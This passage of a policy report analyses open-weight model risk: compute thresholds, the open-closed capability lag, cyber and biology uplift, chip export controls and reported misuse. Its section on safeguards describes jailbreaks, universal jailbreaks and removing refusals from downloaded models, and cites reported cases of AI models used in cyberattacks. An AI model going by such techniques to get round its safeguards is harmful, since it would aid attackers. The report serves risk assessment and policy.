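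Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do for someone with an unusual task. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October.

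Some of the best open-weight models need specialised hardware, so ordinary people have to wait a little longer for similar capabilities they can run themselves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

Someone who wants the capability will therefore train a model only if they can afford to do so before a comparable one is available to download. The next table uses the delay formula to show how large a budget they would need, as a share of the original training cost.

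| Yearly fall in cost | Download arrives after 4 months | Download arrives after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 69% | 40% |
| 10-fold | 46% | 15% |
| 60-fold | 26% | 3% |

Even in the most extreme case, where training costs fall 60-fold a year and open models lag by ten months, a capability that originally cost $500 million would still cost about $16 million to train. That is above the $10 million at which Zhang's richest tier of attackers begins. Whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is right, novices and nearly all criminal groups will be able to download a comparable model before they can afford to train one. How long they wait depends on when a developer publishes such a model, so a rule that only stops small groups from training would hardly change the wait.

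A training restriction can lengthen that wait if it binds the developers who publish their models' weights, which depends heavily on where the limit is set. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, three Chinese open-weight models released between December 2025 and January 2026, each used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban above 10^25 FLOP, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would have allowed all three, while the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden them. Epoch AI gives no compute figures for several newer models, such as Kimi K2.6, so a ban above 10^25 FLOP might cover more of the current models.

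Governments could also slow these developers by denying them chips. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with less compute could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Ho doubts that the first two help them much more than they help the leaders, who also have talented researchers and can copy methods. He thinks training on outputs could shrink a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but probably not close it. If he is right, wider differences in compute should eventually lengthen the lag, though he thinks it had stayed roughly constant up to the time he wrote.

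The lag also depends on business decisions unrelated to compute. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. If a few leading developers of open models stopped publishing them, the lag could grow within months, even without restrictions on training. It could shrink just as quickly if a frontier developer released its best model openly.

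### Capability that a threshold doesn't measure

A training limit works only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. It was a better guide when the EU drafted its AI Act than it is now. According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, the main stage of training then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more compute reliably produced a stronger model.

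Reasoning training has since made the relationship much weaker. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which Epoch AI thinks used less than 10% of GPT-4o's main training compute. At its high setting, which lets it work for longer before answering, o1 raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The analysis suggests that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more ordinary training. Reasoning training also raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the main training stage.

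These gains let a model outperform others trained with far more compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 at which the former US order required developers to report. GPT-5 still scored 150.0 on the ECI, higher than Grok 4, which used more than seven times as much compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

Regulators could count reasoning training and lower their thresholds, but they would still miss the capabilities users add afterwards by letting the model work for longer or connecting it to tools such as a web browser. Two people may therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, even though its training total is the same for both.

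The high cost of heavy inference gives some protection against misuse at first, because only a well-funded group can pay for the hardest tasks, but this protection doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability at this stage falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would then cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. In one case that matches the lower rate, solving about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

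Reasoning training and inference weaken the case for a ban at a fixed compute threshold more than the case for a testing threshold. A ban will forbid some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, and a developer who gets more capability from less compute stays under the threshold. A regulator who is only choosing models to test can tolerate more errors and add other criteria. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear mainly where developers use the most compute, but a slightly weaker model may be dangerous enough to matter for misuse.

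### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to invent and test new methods, so a strict enough limit on it might slow algorithmic progress and stay effective for longer. If a limit reduced the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given capability from 10-fold to 3-fold, someone with a hundredth of the money would wait 4.2 years to reach it instead of 2.0.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on past discoveries. He listed 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments had taken and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

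A cap of eight H100 chips, or a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), would still have allowed about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of these required a lot of hardware to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s, twice the capacity in Barnett's test, so it would have to rely heavily on its separate restrictions on research to slow algorithmic progress.

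However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A strict cap would then prevent many more innovations.

The published experiments also understate how much compute researchers used, because they leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett had no data on methods that closed developers keep secret, and he didn't cover reasoning training. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, run smaller experiments and look for methods that suit small models.

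Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few produced most of the benefit. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances help only when a lot of compute is available. His team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and that advances that depend on large scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He expects chip controls to slow progress, but not stop it, by making such advances harder to find and confirm.

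The Transformer is also on Barnett's list, and its history doesn't fit Josephson's argument very well. Its inventors used one machine with eight 2016-era chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Developers needed much more compute to discover how well it worked in large models, but almost any cap would have allowed the original invention. A cap might therefore do more to keep people from exploiting an idea than from having it. Once someone outside the cap has shown that the idea works, those under the cap can copy it without repeating the large experiments.

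### Which data would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would come from experiments that train models with old and new methods at several scales, up to well beyond 10^18 FLOP, and measure the compute saved at each. These would show whether small training runs benefit as much as large ones, and therefore whether a rate measured at the frontier applies to someone with $5 million. Epoch AI also calls for experiments that separate better algorithms from better data, and for estimates of progress in the later stages of training. Existing studies mostly ignore those stages because few developers publish how much compute they spend on them.

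Developers could help by disclosing the training compute of every model they release, including the compute used for reasoning training and for generating training data with other models. The comparison between Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B depends on outsiders' guesses, and correcting a few figures could change the steepest estimates considerably. On research under a compute cap, Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute their failed experiments used.

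The estimates rely on general tests, many in mathematics, science and programming, rather than direct measures of dangerous capabilities. The cost of useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may fall at a different rate. A government institute with access to tests of dangerous capabilities could record the cheapest model to pass each one, with its date, its training compute and whether anyone could download it. After two or three years, the record would show how long each capability stayed expensive.

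## What a downloaded model adds for someone who intends harm

Most people who want a dangerous capability will be able to download a model that has it long before they could afford to train one. How much harm follows depends on what the model gives them beyond a search engine, ordinary hacking tools and the hosted models they can already use. There is now a good deal of evidence on cyberattacks, most of it from 2026, but much less on biological weapons, and little of that concerns downloaded models directly.

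### What it takes to run one

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of its weights in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has a base of 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At one byte each, they take up 700 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, uses the same base. Compressed to half a byte each, those weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

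An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold GLM-5.3 and the text it is processing. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two such servers. The table uses a rental price of $3 an hour for each H200. Its last row describes a typical model for a home computer.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.4 terabytes | 16 H200s | $48 an hour |
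| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 terabytes | 8 H200s | $24 an hour |
| A model with 30 billion parameters | 15 gigabytes | One good gaming graphics card | Under $1 an hour |

A novice with $1,000, the budget of Zhang's lowest tier, could rent the GLM-5.3 server for about 40 hours, though setting it up takes some skill. A criminal group with several hundred thousand dollars could buy one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not prevent this, because it lets anyone keep 16 H100s, which together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough for GLM-5.3.

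Smaller models need less hardware. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash at home costs about $5,000 to $15,000, and argues that the model can then work on attacks day and night with almost no human involvement. By Epoch AI's measures of general capability, models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year and the largest open-weight models by about four months, so an attacker who runs everything at home gives up several months of progress.

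Many people won't run the model themselves. Other companies host open-weight models and sell cheap access to them, but using these services leaves a record of an account and perhaps a log.

### How far behind they are at hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first public estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level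 of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A longer test, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to find its own way through. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

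Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

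The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices for hosted access, and someone running a private copy might pay more or less.

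More attempts and longer runs can partly make up for a lack of ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research assembled 291 tasks and measured models by how long the tasks they could solve would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Being cheap to run doesn't help a model that can't get past a particular obstacle, however. V4-Pro stalled on AISI's network despite being allowed 100 million tokens.

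The table compares the estimates of the lag.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Open models generally | Lyptus Research's tasks | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer simulated networks | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

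Epoch AI's figure, from October 2026, is at the top of AISI's July range. The two organisations used different tests and different models, so this doesn't mean the lag grew over the summer. Both lags are longer than the four months Epoch AI found on general tests, which suggests that developers of open models have caught up more slowly in hacking than in other work.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web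 code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit makes the target run the attacker's own code. Leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could attack a well-defended network.

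The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would have had few examples of such work in its training data. If this explanation is right, access controls on a hosted model also limited what a rival could copy from it.

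That protection didn't last long, because developers can teach hacking without a teacher model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to later training. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

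Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which the company had shown only to trusted organisations five months earlier, and found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete working exploits, meaning programs that take advantage of a flaw (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its models as dangerous, but AISI's later results are consistent with these findings.

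In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag between open and closed models has broadly held while the ability available to everyone has risen. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Attackers can therefore get much better tools every year even if the lag stays at about five months.

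### Attacks built from published security fixes

Simulated networks contain flaws that their designers put there, but an experiment by Epoch AI used a current browser. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the correction has a short time to use it. This used to take scarce expertise. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information available on the day of each release. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. A user who opened the attacker's page could have lost files and saved passwords without clicking on anything.

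The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on a realistic test environment and early trials, and a real attacker would have to do some of this too. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite another $100,000 or so of computing. Even so, the cost is small for an attack on a browser with about 200 million users, and a criminal group could spread the cost of preparation over many victims.

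Closed models can do this work too. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could build some with their safeguards turned off. GLM-5.3 made this capability more widely available. Epoch AI's researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, refused their requests. They would not have needed to download the model. Several companies could offer it because its weights were published, and an attacker needs only one company with lax checks.

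### Whether safeguards last

Several organisations have tested whether leading open-weight models refuse harmful requests before anyone tampers with them, and the results differ. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its training.

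The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. GLM-5.2 refused when the request stated a criminal purpose, but it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no criminal purpose, and an attacker has no reason to state one. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

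Hosted models aren't secure either. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", disguises that work for many kinds of harmful request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, and for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards. A company can keep strengthening the safeguards on a hosted model, but not once it has published the weights.

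Researchers have tried to make trained refusals harder to remove, with limited success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined methods whose developers had reported strong resistance. They found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail, so a safeguard that withstands its developers' own attacks may not withstand others.

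Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which automatic filters had removed text relevant to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and didn't measurably harm unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, applied after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much.

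However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information they had never learned when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore protects better against misuse of knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere than of knowledge in the open literature. The models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

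Later work has addressed the filter's mistakes. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported that filtering reduced a model's score above random guessing by 33% on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without a significant loss on ordinary tests. This reduction is useful but leaves most of the measured ability in place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. The experiments used small models and ordinary subjects, such as the biology in Wikipedia.

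*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights, even though hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Maier calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits unusually frank. A few weeks later, the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The cut may have reduced its ability to write exploits, but it didn't prevent the model from completing whole attacks, which require other skills too.

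### Uplift in biology

The largest laboratory trial of uplift so far found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

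The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

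A rough calculation shows how little such a trial can reveal about rare successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 6% succeed without AI and 12% with it, n is about 350. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group, so they could easily have missed a doubling. Even to detect a tripling, each group would have needed about 110.

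AI helps far more with written work. AISI found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems solved at a computer. About nine in ten of those with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A downloaded model adds less if hosted models already answer such questions.

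These findings are consistent with each other if novices fail mainly because they can't do the physical work. Improving the written advice would then help only a little, and later models might not change much. But some of the novices in Hong's trial may have failed because the models gave poor advice, or because they asked the wrong questions. In that case, models that can spot and correct a beginner's mistakes could make a large difference. AISI reports that leading models in 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on laboratory problems. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right for models released after mid-2025, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists.

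The trial is still relevant to open weights, because the best open-weight models had probably caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 by early or mid-2026. Someone who downloads one now has at least the kind of help that made no clear difference in the trial. Direct evidence on downloaded models is scarcer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, but it still fell short of the company's closed model o3. They judged that it might add slightly to what other open-weight models could do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test didn't check whether the answers were correct.

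The case for withholding model weights to prevent biological attacks rests more on what future models might do than on measured harm from current ones. It may still be a good case, because a single successful attack could do so much harm.

### The record of misuse

Most well-documented misuse involves hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about thirty targets, which succeeded in only a few cases. Amazon reported in February 2026 that an attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, moving on from well-defended targets.

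Cases with open-weight models are fewer and tend to be smaller. Google reported in November 2025 that a Russian military hacking group had deployed malware in Ukraine that used Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, to write its commands. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but turned out to be an academic prototype. Axios mentions a more recent attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, though open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

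These reports can't show which kind of model criminals use more. Anthropic found its cases because it could read the requests, but nobody holds such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators learn about such a copy only if they seize the attacker's computer or the attacker makes a mistake. Even the Russian case came to light partly because the software contained its instructions to the model and sent them to a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face. A group that ran the model on its own server would have left fewer traces.

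Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the argument for banning open models (Blanco). A month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. But victims notice serious attacks whatever the tool, so if GLM-5.3 had suddenly made such attacks easy for thousands of people, a sharp rise should have been visible even without attribution. The lack of known cases is therefore modest evidence against an immediate disaster, but very weak evidence about slower growth in crime.

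Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects the slower kind. He describes cybercrime as an economy of specialists, including brokers who sell access to networks and markets for hacking tools, in which no single task limits everyone. For criminals, a model they run privately that is fairly good at many tasks could then matter more than a closed one that is excellent at finding flaws. They could manage teams of AI agents through a whole attack with no provider watching. Saxe is arguing about what GLM-5.2 makes possible, and his support comes from Anthropic's reports about hosted models, which show that criminals want this kind of help and will risk a ban to get it.

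On current evidence, open weights add a real risk of cyberattacks. They give criminals abilities that closed developers were restricting a few months earlier, at low cost and with little chance that the model will refuse. How much damage this has added is unknown.

### A study that could settle the dispute

Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, and the trials compare people with AI against people without it. Neither compares a downloaded model with a hosted one, although decisions about publishing weights depend on that comparison. A better trial would randomly assign people to work with ordinary tools alone, a closed model with its normal safeguards, or the best open-weight model after specialists had removed its refusals. A fourth group, using the closed model without safeguards, would help separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the open model being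 less capable.

For cyberattacks, the participants should include novices and small teams with the skills of a criminal group. They would attack purpose-built networks with working alarms and human defenders. The organisers would record how often each group succeeded, at what cost, and how soon the defenders noticed. If people with the open model did no better than people with the safeguarded one, withholding weights would prevent little harm. If they did much better, and almost as well as people using the closed model without safeguards, the case for withholding weights would be strong as long as no similar model could be downloaded.

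For biology, the trial would use harmless organisms and judge each step of the work, because so few people complete every step that comparing complete successes would require hundreds of people in each group. Organisers would need to repeat both trials about once a year with the newest models and share any dangerous details with governments privately.

A trial still can't show how often real criminals choose open models. To measure that, police and the firms that investigate break-ins would have to record any evidence of which model an attacker used in a common format, entering "unknown" when they couldn't identify it. Investigators will never identify every model, but if they examined seized computers the same way each year, they could see whether private copies were turning up more often and whether attackers who had them did more damage than those who didn't.

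## How well chip controls and training rules have been enforced

A limit on training compute could delay misuse if it constrained the developers whose models other people download. No government has imposed one, so its effectiveness is untested. Laws that mention training compute only impose duties on developers that carry out large training runs. The closest thing to a test is the American effort, begun in 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China.

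### What the laws ask of developers

The EU and California each have a compute threshold in force, and a US executive order imposed another until January 2025. The table draws on summaries in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
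| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | In force, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the training run, its cybersecurity and its risk management | Ended in January 2025 |

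None of these rules stops a developer from training a model of any size. The EU can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the weights would still exist and the developer could use or sell the model elsewhere. Only the repealed order had a lower threshold for biological models, which may be dangerous at far less training compute than general-purpose models.

The EU counts compute more broadly than Heim and Koessler recommended. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it includes all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. The count should therefore include reasoning training. The threshold does not adjust automatically as training runs grow, although officials can change it.

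Regulators also have to trust developers' figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking reported compute or detecting unreported training runs. The American order showed that a government could set up compute reporting, but it ended before anyone had tested whether the reporting could catch a developer determined to cheat.

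California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of what Grok 4 cost to train, so it is unlikely to deter a frontier developer by itself. The European fines are more serious, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

The European Commission gained the power to impose those fines, evaluate models and restrict access to them on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models fall in the highest-risk category. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI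 Office's first requests for information*). No fine was publicly known by early December. Four months is too short to judge the system, and the Commission has not yet shown how it would respond to a developer that refused to cooperate.

### The changing rules on chips for China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

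In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip imports by most of the world. Countries in the middle tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, would each have been limited to about 50,000 H100s over three years (Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025)). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally repealed most of it, including controls on model weights, only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

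Meanwhile the government had relaxed its policy towards China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, lets officials decide case by case on chips below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. But three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said the official in charge of the bureau had been pressing staff to approve sales faster.

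The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because smugglers might send them on to China. American-owned companies in those countries are mostly exempt. In under two years, the government has introduced, abandoned and partly replaced a worldwide system, and has begun allowing sales to China of chips that it used to block. These changes make it hard for companies to plan, and researchers studying whether the controls worked need to specify which ones they mean.

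### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Tim Fist made one of the first careful estimates of smuggling in a June 2025 report for a Washington think tank, CNAS (2025). They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They worked mainly from press reports, allowing for doubts about their accuracy, and also searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. These claims implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

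Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from smuggling cases in indictments and investigative reporting, which involved chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it gave a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of the range is close to the total from known cases, so the real number could be much higher than that total but probably isn't much lower.

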